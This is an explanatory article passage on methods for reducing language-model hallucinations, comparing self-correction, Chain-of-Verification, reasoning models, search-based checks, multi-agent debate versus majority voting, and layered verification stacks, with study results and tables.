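CoVe is one of a family of methods in which a model reviews its own answer without outside help. In 2023 several research groups reported large gains from such methods. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that most of the gains disappeared under fairer conditions. They asked models to solve a problem, then criticise the solution and answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of criticism and revision.

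| Model | School maths, first answer | School maths, after review | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every score fell after the models reviewed their answers. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than corrected a wrong one. The losses were large on the common-sense questions because the wrong options all sound relevant, and a prompt to look for problems nudges the model towards another option. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best of three review prompts reduced each score by only half a percentage point, so the fairest summary is that reviewing achieved nothing for the stronger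 models.

Some earlier studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and GPT-3.5's common-sense score rises from 75.8% to 89.7%, but a chatbot in use has no correct answers to check against. Another study started with a poor prompt for a task that requires a text to include certain words, and its published score rose from 44% to 67% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after correcting itself.

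These results don't refute CoVe, because most of the questions test reasoning and the model's first answer stayed in its context during the review, which factored CoVe avoids. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of self-correction by prompting alone in general tasks, though they name CoVe as an exception. A list of politicians splits into separate names, and checking where one person was born is much easier than producing the list. Many real tasks are harder to divide into separate checks, such as judging a legal argument, which can be wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

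Kamoi and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-correction to how models criticize their drafts rather than how they revise them, since models revise well when they receive reliable feedback. They also point out that few studies compared self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as majority voting. Multi-agent debate needs to be compared with these methods too.

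### Whether reasoning models change the result

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, already check themselves as they go, often writing "Wait" or "Hmm" and then reconsidering. In Tsui's tests, these models had little or no difficulty correcting mistakes inserted into their own text. Ordinary chatbots did worse, largely because their training examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it, while examples for reasoning models show this constantly. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the ordinary models' disadvantage by 89.3%.

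In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of several open-weight models and found that even models without training in long chains of thought often corrected the errors. They suggest that reasoning models amplify an existing ability of language models to correct themselves.

Asking a newer model to review its finished answer often helps, but the benefit depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The table shows results for two of them on logic puzzles, where the model must find values that satisfy a formula, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. All figures are percentages of the questions.

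| Model | Task | Right before | Right after | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expert questions | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Logic puzzles | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expert questions | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

A model can check its solution to a logic puzzle by putting the values into the formula, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one on the puzzles. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a fifth of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and corrected only slightly more than it made wrong. Neither model's gain on these questions was statistically significant. Recalling an obscure fact is more like answering the expert questions than solving the puzzles, because the model can't use anything in the question to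 test its answer.

Thinking before answering has a similarly mixed effect on factual questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA quiz questions with thinking switched on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter model, thinking changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 10.22% and 6.27%. Some answers would probably change on any second attempt, but the chains of thought behind the answers that became wrong often express doubt, which suggests that the reasoning led the model away from a correct answer.

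Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and also allowed the models to abstain. The percentages below are of all questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used their minimal thinking setting instead of turning thinking off completely.

| Model | Right, no thinking | Right, thinking | Wrong, no thinking | Wrong, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
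| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |

With thinking, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so its weights must have contained many answers that it could not produce without thinking first. Qwen3-8B gave no more right answers but far fewer wrong ones, because it abstained on 67% of the questions instead of 19%. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many questions that it had previously declined, and often got them wrong.

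Once a model reasons before answering, reasoning for longer adds little accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models at different levels of effort and found that more effort did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose at the highest effort by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Errors can also snowball within the reasoning that was supposed to catch them. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details, and finally gave the wrong year with confidence.

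These models date from 2025, but the pattern has not disappeared. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, has a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at high effort than at medium effort. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the supplied material carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next.

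*PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but no increase when the models had more room to think. The training method may matter more than the length of thinking. According to *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), models trained only with reinforcement learning, or only on worked examples, could make more factual errors than models without reasoning, while combining the two methods worked better.

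None of these experiments tests CoVe itself on a reasoning model. But they suggest it would help less than it did in 2023, because a model that reasons before answering has already caught many of the errors that CoVe's separate questions would expose. The remaining errors more often come from missing or false information in the model's weights, which CoVe cannot correct either.

### Answering the questions by search

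The software can send a verification question, such as where Bloomberg was born, to a search engine or a document collection and have the model answer from the results rather than from memory. This brings in information from outside the model's weights, so the theorem no longer applies. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested this extension and expected further gains, but did not test it.

Verification questions make good search queries because the draft supplies a name to search for. A page listing politicians by place of birth may be incomplete or may not exist, but almost any biography of Bloomberg gives his birthplace. Kamoi and colleagues identify this as a case where correcting an answer has an advantage over writing a better one from the start, since some useful searches are possible only after the model has proposed an answer.

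The surveyed studies broadly agree that self-correction works when the feedback comes from a reliable outside source. For example, a method called CRITIC improved answers to HotpotQA questions when the model could search the web during the review, but not when it had to review its answers from memory.

The benefit of verification is hard to measure fairly when only the check can use a search engine, as in RARR, another method in the survey. The model writes its draft from memory, so the final answer improves partly because of the search, which the system could have done at the start. To isolate what the verification questions contribute, an experiment has to let the model search while drafting too, and compare the results with and without the check.

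In the clearest recent test, which measured search in general rather than CoVe with search, extra checking helped only when the model had new information to check against. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that required finding and connecting obscure facts. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

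The early biography experiments support the same conclusion. PerplexityAI, a search-based product, scored 61.6% overall, below the 71.4% of Llama 65B with CoVe, but it did better on the rarest facts. A model is least likely to have those facts in its weights, and verification questions cannot recover facts that are missing from them.

Search also exposes the check to retrieval errors. The results may be outdated or about another person of the same name. A wrong page can even lead the model to replace a correct claim with a false one, as GPT-4o often did in the *ClashEval* experiments. The system therefore needs a rule for when search results contradict the draft, such as requiring a second source before it deletes a claim.

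## Multi-agent debate: how it works, and whether it beats a simple vote

Chain-of-Verification cannot catch a mistake that the model repeats when it checks its draft. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model, called agents, compare their answers in the hope that agents that make different mistakes will correct one another. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is a simpler way to use these differences. It collects several independent answers and takes the most common one, with no exchange between the agents. Debate takes more computation than a vote, so it is only worth using if the exchange improves on the vote's result.

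### The procedure and its first results

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard version of multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Suppose three agents, all instances of the same model, must calculate 12 + 15 × 21 + 30 − 3 × 27. Each answers separately, and their answers can differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Two agents multiply before adding and get the correct answer, 276. The third adds 12 and 15 first and gets 516.

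The software then pastes the other two agents' solutions, including the working, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The third agent now has two solutions in front of it that do the multiplication first, and may correct its own. The other two have also read the wrong solution, and one of them could switch to it. The software can repeat this for more rounds, and the most common answer after the last round is the result. Biographies and other long texts are never identical, so there is nothing to count, and researchers score each agent's final version instead. (Debate staged for a human judge, in which two models argue opposite sides and a person decides who is right, is a different proposal, meant to help people supervise AI systems.)

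Du and colleagues ran three GPT-3.5 agents for two rounds of debate. The table gives their scores in percent. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects. The biography score measures agreement with reference facts.

| Task | One agent | One agent, reviewing its answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
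| Grade-school maths | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

Debate beat a single agent on every task, and these gains made the method popular. The evidence that the exchange between agents itself helped is weaker. On grade-school maths, debate got only four more questions right out of 100 than the vote did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate clearly beat voting only on arithmetic, and the other two tasks have no voting results for comparison.

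Debate also used more answers than the vote, because every revision is another answer. Huang and colleagues, who published tests of self-correction the same year, gave each method nine answers per question on grade-school maths. The vote was right about 88% of the time and debate about 83%.

### What a vote achieves without any exchange

Suppose that three agents are each right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that there are only two possible answers. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

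0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and adding more such agents lowers that further.

| Each agent right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

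How much a vote improves on a single agent depends on how independent the agents' errors are. If agents that are each right 70% of the time always make the same mistakes, their vote is also right 70% of the time, whether there are three of them or nine. If three such agents behave like copies on half of the questions and independently on the rest, their vote is right 74% of the time.

A standard formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit. If *n* agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as

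*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine agents are worth 1.8 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than two.

With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even if most agents are wrong. If 40% of the answers are right and the other 60% are spread evenly over three wrong options, the right answer wins with 40% of the vote against 20% for each wrong option. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives the general condition. Let *c* be the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. A large group of independent agents will choose the right answer if each agent's probability of being right is above *c* / (1 + *c*). That threshold is 25% when *c* is one third, and 50% when all the wrong answers are the same.

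Voting corrects arithmetic slips well because they tend to produce many different wrong answers. It helps much less when a common misconception produces the same wrong answer repeatedly.

Correlation also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the example with independent agents that are each 70% accurate, all three agree on 37% of the questions, and their shared answer is right 93% of the time. If the agents are copies, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time. A user who sees three matching answers can't tell which case applies.

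### Debate against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from that of voting. They tested teams of five agents on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school maths, medical exam questions, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing which of two chatbot responses people had preferred. In full debate, every agent read every other agent's answer. In sparse debate, each agent read only some of the others' answers, and in central debate, one agent read all the answers and wrote the update. The vote counted the agents' five initial answers, with no debate. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

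| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Central debate, 2 rounds | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Majority vote | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The vote had the best average for both models and used a third as many answers as two rounds of full debate.

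The vote's lead is less uniform than the averages suggest. For Qwen, most of it comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time, a single agent 81% and two-round full debate 76%, so debate lowered accuracy there. On the five benchmarks left after excluding arithmetic and school maths, full debate averages 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. For Llama, the vote still leads on those five, 66.1% to 64.7%. The two methods are therefore close on questions of knowledge and judgement, and which one is more accurate depends on the model.

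Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where the vote scored 94.3% on school maths and full debate scored 94.0%. Giving the agents different roles helped only on the medical questions, where a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% with debate and 82.4% with a vote.

### Why talking need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a model of debate that resembles a classic puzzle about drawing balls from an urn.

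An agent's belief can be modeled as an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random, so it has a 0.7 probability of being right. Five agents with identical urns each give an answer, and on average 3.5 of the five answers are right. Every agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each. The urn now holds 15 balls, of which on average 10.5 are for the right answer, so the agent's average probability of being right is still 0.7.

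A particular debate can still go either way. If all five initial answers are right, each agent's probability of being right rises to 12/15, or 80%. If only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. Averaged over all the possible outcomes, the rises and falls cancel exactly. The next round starts from the new urns, and the same reasoning applies to it. In symbols, if *p*ₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*,

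E[*p*ₜ | everything up to round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The final vote still amplifies a small advantage, but in this example it does so slightly less well than a vote without debate. A vote on the five initial answers is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote after one round of exchange is right 82.6% of the time. The agents have all added the same balls, so their errors are no longer independent.

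The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first is that an agent's answers follow its belief as in the urn model. The second is that the agents whose answers it reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as it does, which is true if identical agents all read one another. The third is that every answer counts equally, regardless of the argument behind it. Anyone who expects debate to work will reject this third assumption, because they hope sound arguments will be more convincing than faulty ones. If right answers added two balls to the urn and wrong ones added one, accuracy would rise with every round.

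The mathematics therefore shows that debate needs agents that can tell good arguments from bad ones, not that debate fails. Only experiments can show whether agents have this ability. In Choi and colleagues' own tests, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts.

They then tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When the software froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, Qwen's average rose to about 83%, but this requires knowing the right answers. Two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct one. One let agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, and the other had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both did better than ordinary debate, but the best result was 76%, just below the plain vote's 77%.

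### How agents come to agree on a wrong answer

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates in teams of ten agents for three rounds, with each agent reading what the other nine wrote. In one comparison, the agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. In another, they read reasoning about different problems. All the teams voted at the end. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 hard MMLU questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting.

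| Model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Qwen and Ministral did significantly better when their agents worked alone than when they debated. For Llama, the difference could be due to chance. Oddly, Qwen and Ministral did better when their agents read solutions to unrelated problems than when they read solutions to the problem at hand. The 66.7% result does not prove that a single model can correct itself, because it combines revision with a vote among ten agents.

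On a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, Ministral scored much lower with debate (20.7%) than when revising alone (48.3%). That result deserves less weight because answers were limited to 350 tokens, and the researchers found that long messages from other agents could make Ministral reach the limit before it finished.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the loss to conformity. On the MMLU questions, they found that Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. By the end, 90.1% of a debating team's agents gave the same answer, compared with 81.7% when they worked alone, yet the debating teams were wrong more often. At least one agent had the right answer on 74.3% of the questions, so the teams discarded many correct answers.

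One suspected cause is training that rewards agreeable responses. Following the majority is often sensible, because several agents together are usually more reliable than one. But an agent that has switched to its neighbours' answer no longer supplies independent evidence, and the final vote still counts it as if it did.

The agents' individual changes of answer roughly balanced out. Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. If 57 of 100 answers were right beforehand, about seven would become wrong and about eight would become right at those rates, close to the balance the urn model predicts.

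The agents' confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. Debating Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 95% when about 60% of them were right. Agents with right answers were only 1.4 percentage points more confident than those with wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points among agents that worked alone.

Longer discussions don't seem to solve this problem. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that talked for one to ten rounds before voting on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, although it jumped at the tenth. Adding agents raised accuracy slightly. The evidence comes from one dataset and one model, Llama 3 8B, which scored only 52–56% on its own, so the trend may not hold for better models.

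Making the agents work more independently did help in that study. In the ordinary setup, the first agent proposed an answer and the others mostly refined it. Making every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy by 3.3% on average. Letting agents see only the previous round's solutions, with no further discussion, raised it by 7.4%. Telling them to be more critical made no reliable difference.

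### Mistakes that different models share

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, using models from different companies may help. How much it helps depends on how different their mistakes are, and those mistakes are often similar.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two Llama models, one built on the other's language model, unsurprisingly chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, which makes voting less useful for the models one would most like to combine.

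*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models failed on a question, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't identify which one. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason the vote did worse than the best model, because a vote also gives the weakest model's answer as much weight as the strongest's.

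Models can give the same wrong answer with high confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models in the test were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually had high confidence scores. This is only weak evidence, because the test had few questions and the overlap in wrong options was not always statistically significant.

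Debate is unlikely to help in such cases, because no agent supplies the right answer. *Remember and Reweight* (2026), which proposes an improved form of debate, tested it on questions where most agents had started out wrong. On the economics questions, all three debate methods tested, including the new one, ended with accuracy below 10%.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate with three agents and three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair comparison gives the vote nine answers too. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* for 23 open-weight models from eleven developers. The table shows average accuracy in percent. For biographies, it shows the percentage of claims that a reference article supports, counting only claims the article either supports or contradicts.

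| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

On the first four tasks, debate averaged 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate clearly beat a single agent on three of these tasks, which confirms the early reports, but a vote over nine answers without discussion did just as well. The only significant difference between debate and voting on these tasks was on common sense, where the vote did better.

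Ferreira and colleagues found that corrections outnumbered harmful changes in all of their comparisons. This suggests that agents can respond to argument, and is more encouraging than the urn model. Almost all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat. However, using the same effort to take more independent samples improved accuracy at least as much.

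Even when debate and the vote each use nine answers, the comparison favors debate, because its agents also have to read each other's answers, which takes more computation. In this study, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote and took 1.6 times as long. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as revising alone.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le count reading and writing against one limit. Suppose an agent can handle *W* tokens in total, the question takes up *q*, each message from another agent *m*, and fixed instructions *c*. With *n* agents, each has

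*W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

tokens left for its own reasoning. If the limit is 4,000, the question takes 200, each message 500 and the instructions 100, an agent in a team of three has 2,700 tokens left. In a team of eight it has 200, which may not be enough to finish a solution. An agent that only votes keeps 3,700 however many others there are.

In their tests, with five open models and 980 combinations of token limit and team size, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of cases. Debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Voting and debate performed almost equally when the token limit was high. Leading models now accept very long inputs, so they will rarely reach the limit on a short question, but the operator still pays for every token they read.

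In one workshop study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting at equal computing time, but the difference was within the margin of error. The study suggests that money is better spent on a larger model, since a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model beat every debate or voting setup that used the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

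Technical mistakes can also distort these comparisons. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that long debates sometimes exceeded the space their software reserved for the prompt, and the software gave no warning. Before they fixed this, debate seemed to score 1.8 points lower than the vote. Some of the worst published results for debate may have a similar cause.

### Where debate has beaten a vote

Defenders of debate accept much of this but argue that the basic procedure is too crude. They propose three main improvements: mixing different models, filtering the messages, and debating only when it is likely to help.

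The results for mixed teams conflict. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average. However, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents.

*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) reports that one version of debate among a Grok, a GPT and a Mistral model, which prunes the discussion as it proceeds, beat every form of voting on every benchmark in the study. The comparison is demanding because the vote gets extra samples to offset the computation that debate uses for communication. Other versions of debate lost to a mixed vote on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. *Remember and Reweight* also reports higher average accuracy for debate than for a nine-answer vote on three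 models. Its agents draw on a memory of earlier cases and weigh answers by confidence, so the improvement may owe as much to these additions as to the exchange. The comparison also matches only the number of answers, not the computation needed to read them.

Filtering tackles conformity directly. In *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a separate model selects which answers the agents read in the next round, favouring those that disagree with the majority and with each other. In one example, two agents answered an arithmetic problem with 117 and one with 124, the correct answer. Ordinary debate stayed with 117. With the filter, the repeated wrong answer no longer outweighed the right one, and the agents settled on 124. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks, with four agents.

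| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Filtered debate beat the vote by 1 to 6 points and the next-best method by 1 to 3. These gains are real, but the comparison favours debate in two ways. The vote used only four answers, while debate added further rounds and filtering. The researchers also reported the better of two rounds for each debate method, and an operator could not know in advance which round that would be. On the medical exam questions, which come closest of the six benchmarks to testing factual knowledge, filtered debate beat the vote by only 0.1 to 1.5 points.

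Selective debate saves money by starting with a vote and debating only some questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, collected three independent answers to each of 300 questions that require combining facts from supplied passages. Two agents then criticised each other's answers, and a moderator gave a verdict. The table shows when debate improved on the vote for Llama 3.1 8B.

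| The three answers | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Debate repaired | Debate spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate often helped and rarely did harm. Debating only those questions and voting on the rest gave 45.0% overall, 1.3 points more than debating every question and 4.7 more than voting on every question. With Ministral 3 8B, the same rule gained 1.7 points over the better of the two single methods. Neither the 1.3-point nor the 1.7-point gain was statistically significant. Both models could also write more in a debate than they typically did for a vote.

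The table also shows why the gain is so small. Debate corrected the vote on 47 questions. All three answers had agreed on 17 of them, and two had agreed on another 14. A rule based on disagreement misses these 31. Asking the model whether it had doubts didn't help either. When Hu and colleagues asked Llama for one reason a unanimous answer might be wrong and whether to change the answer, it changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the prompt may have caused this.

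Better voting is an alternative to all three improvements. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 answers per question from a small Qwen3 model into 16 groups. A group whose answers agreed kept most of its vote, while a divided group passed most of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions from 40.7% to 42.2%, without any exchange between agents. The gain is similar to those from selective debate, although most operators wouldn't pay for 128 answers per question.

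### From exam questions to factual writing

Most of these experiments use open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. This choice is reasonable because researchers can afford to run small models thousands of times, and these models still fail often enough on standard tests to leave room for improvement through debate. But stronger models may be better at recognising a sound argument, or more inclined to agree with one another. A preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, which found a conformity rate of 95.4% in a 32-billion-parameter model, suggests the second possibility. They did not test reasoning models.

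Another limitation is that most of the tasks are multiple-choice questions or sums, with one short answer that software can count. Hallucinations in practice often occur in longer answers, where an agent might correct one date and introduce a wrong place name. Du and colleagues found that debate raised scores on biographies by almost eight points. Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of only one point from debate, from 54.6% to 55.6%, and of nearly ten points from the nine independent answers. That last figure is harder to interpret than the others because there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over nine different biographies, so the result depends on how one combines and scores them. Choi and colleagues saw almost no change from debate on news summaries, but they measured word overlap with a reference summary, which is a poor measure of factual accuracy.

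Accuracy scores on exam questions also don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Requiring agents to agree may help them recognise when to abstain. In Kaesberg and colleagues' tests on reading passages, teams that had to reach a consensus were better than voting teams at recognising questions the passage didn't answer, and requiring unanimity worked best. However, the consensus teams were worse at answering questions when the passage did contain the answer.

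A plain vote can also be used to decide when to abstain. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with Llama, the three-answer vote got 121 of the 300 questions right and 179 wrong. If the software declined to answer whenever all three answers differed, it would withhold 62 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Debating those 74 questions instead would produce 14 more right answers than the vote, but would still leave 48 wrong ones. For reducing hallucinations, abstaining is the better choice, and it requires no computation beyond the vote. The software would still give wrong answers to the 61 questions on which all three answers were the same and wrong.

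## What happens when the methods are combined, and what they cost

Retrieval, self-checking and comparison between models each miss some errors, so developers often combine them and send doubtful cases to a person. An added step can catch errors that the earlier ones missed, but it costs money, takes time and sometimes makes a correct answer wrong. The benefit of combining steps depends largely on whether they miss the same errors.

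### A typical stack

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company FlowX.AI for work such as extracting data from insurance claims. It retrieves passages from approved documents, and a model drafts an answer from them. Fixed rules limit which steps the model can take. A language model then scores how well the passages support the draft, while ordinary software looks for each extracted value in the source document and checks, for example, that the items on an invoice add up to the total. If the scores are too low, the system searches again, declines to answer or passes the case to a person. It also logs every step and monitors quality over time.

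Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, add a consistency test in which the system asks the model for the same fact in two wordings. If the model gives a company's quarterly profit as $3.7 billion in one answer and $4.1 billion in the other, the system applies stricter checks.

Răduță and colleagues use "zero hallucination" to mean that errors should not reach the user unnoticed, though the model may still make them. They multiply the layers' miss rates to calculate the share of errors that get past every layer, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. The figures in their insurance example are illustrative, so they do not test this assumption.

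### What each layer added in a cardiology test

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured each layer of such a stack. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from parametric memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each draft into single claims and checked them against retrieved guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims the checker rejected, in up to three rounds. The experiment used four search settings with three runs of each, producing 1,920 final answers. The researchers reviewed every claim the checker rejected in the first drafts, and a physician confirmed which ones were real errors.

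| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking claims against passages | 606 claims rejected, of which 284 (47%) were real errors |
| Smaller passages, filtered by guideline and section | Share of rejections that were right rose from 45% to 51% |
| Rewriting rejected claims | 49 real errors remained among the claims still rejected at the end, 17 of them introduced by the rewriting |
| Three runs instead of one | Share of the 59 known distinct errors found rose from 36–41% to 71–80% |
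| Second checker that must confirm each rejection | Share of rejections that were right would rise to 61%, but 50 of the 284 real errors would get through |

The last row is a further calculation from the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which Masimov and colleagues also used as a second checker.

In the paper's headline result, only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a real error. This figure covers only claims that the checker still rejected at the end, so it leaves out errors in the claims it accepted. To estimate those, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7–6.7%). That is about 450 errors among 14,274 claims, or roughly one for every four answers. On this estimate, the checker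 missed more errors than it caught, and the true share of faulty answers is probably well above 1.7%.

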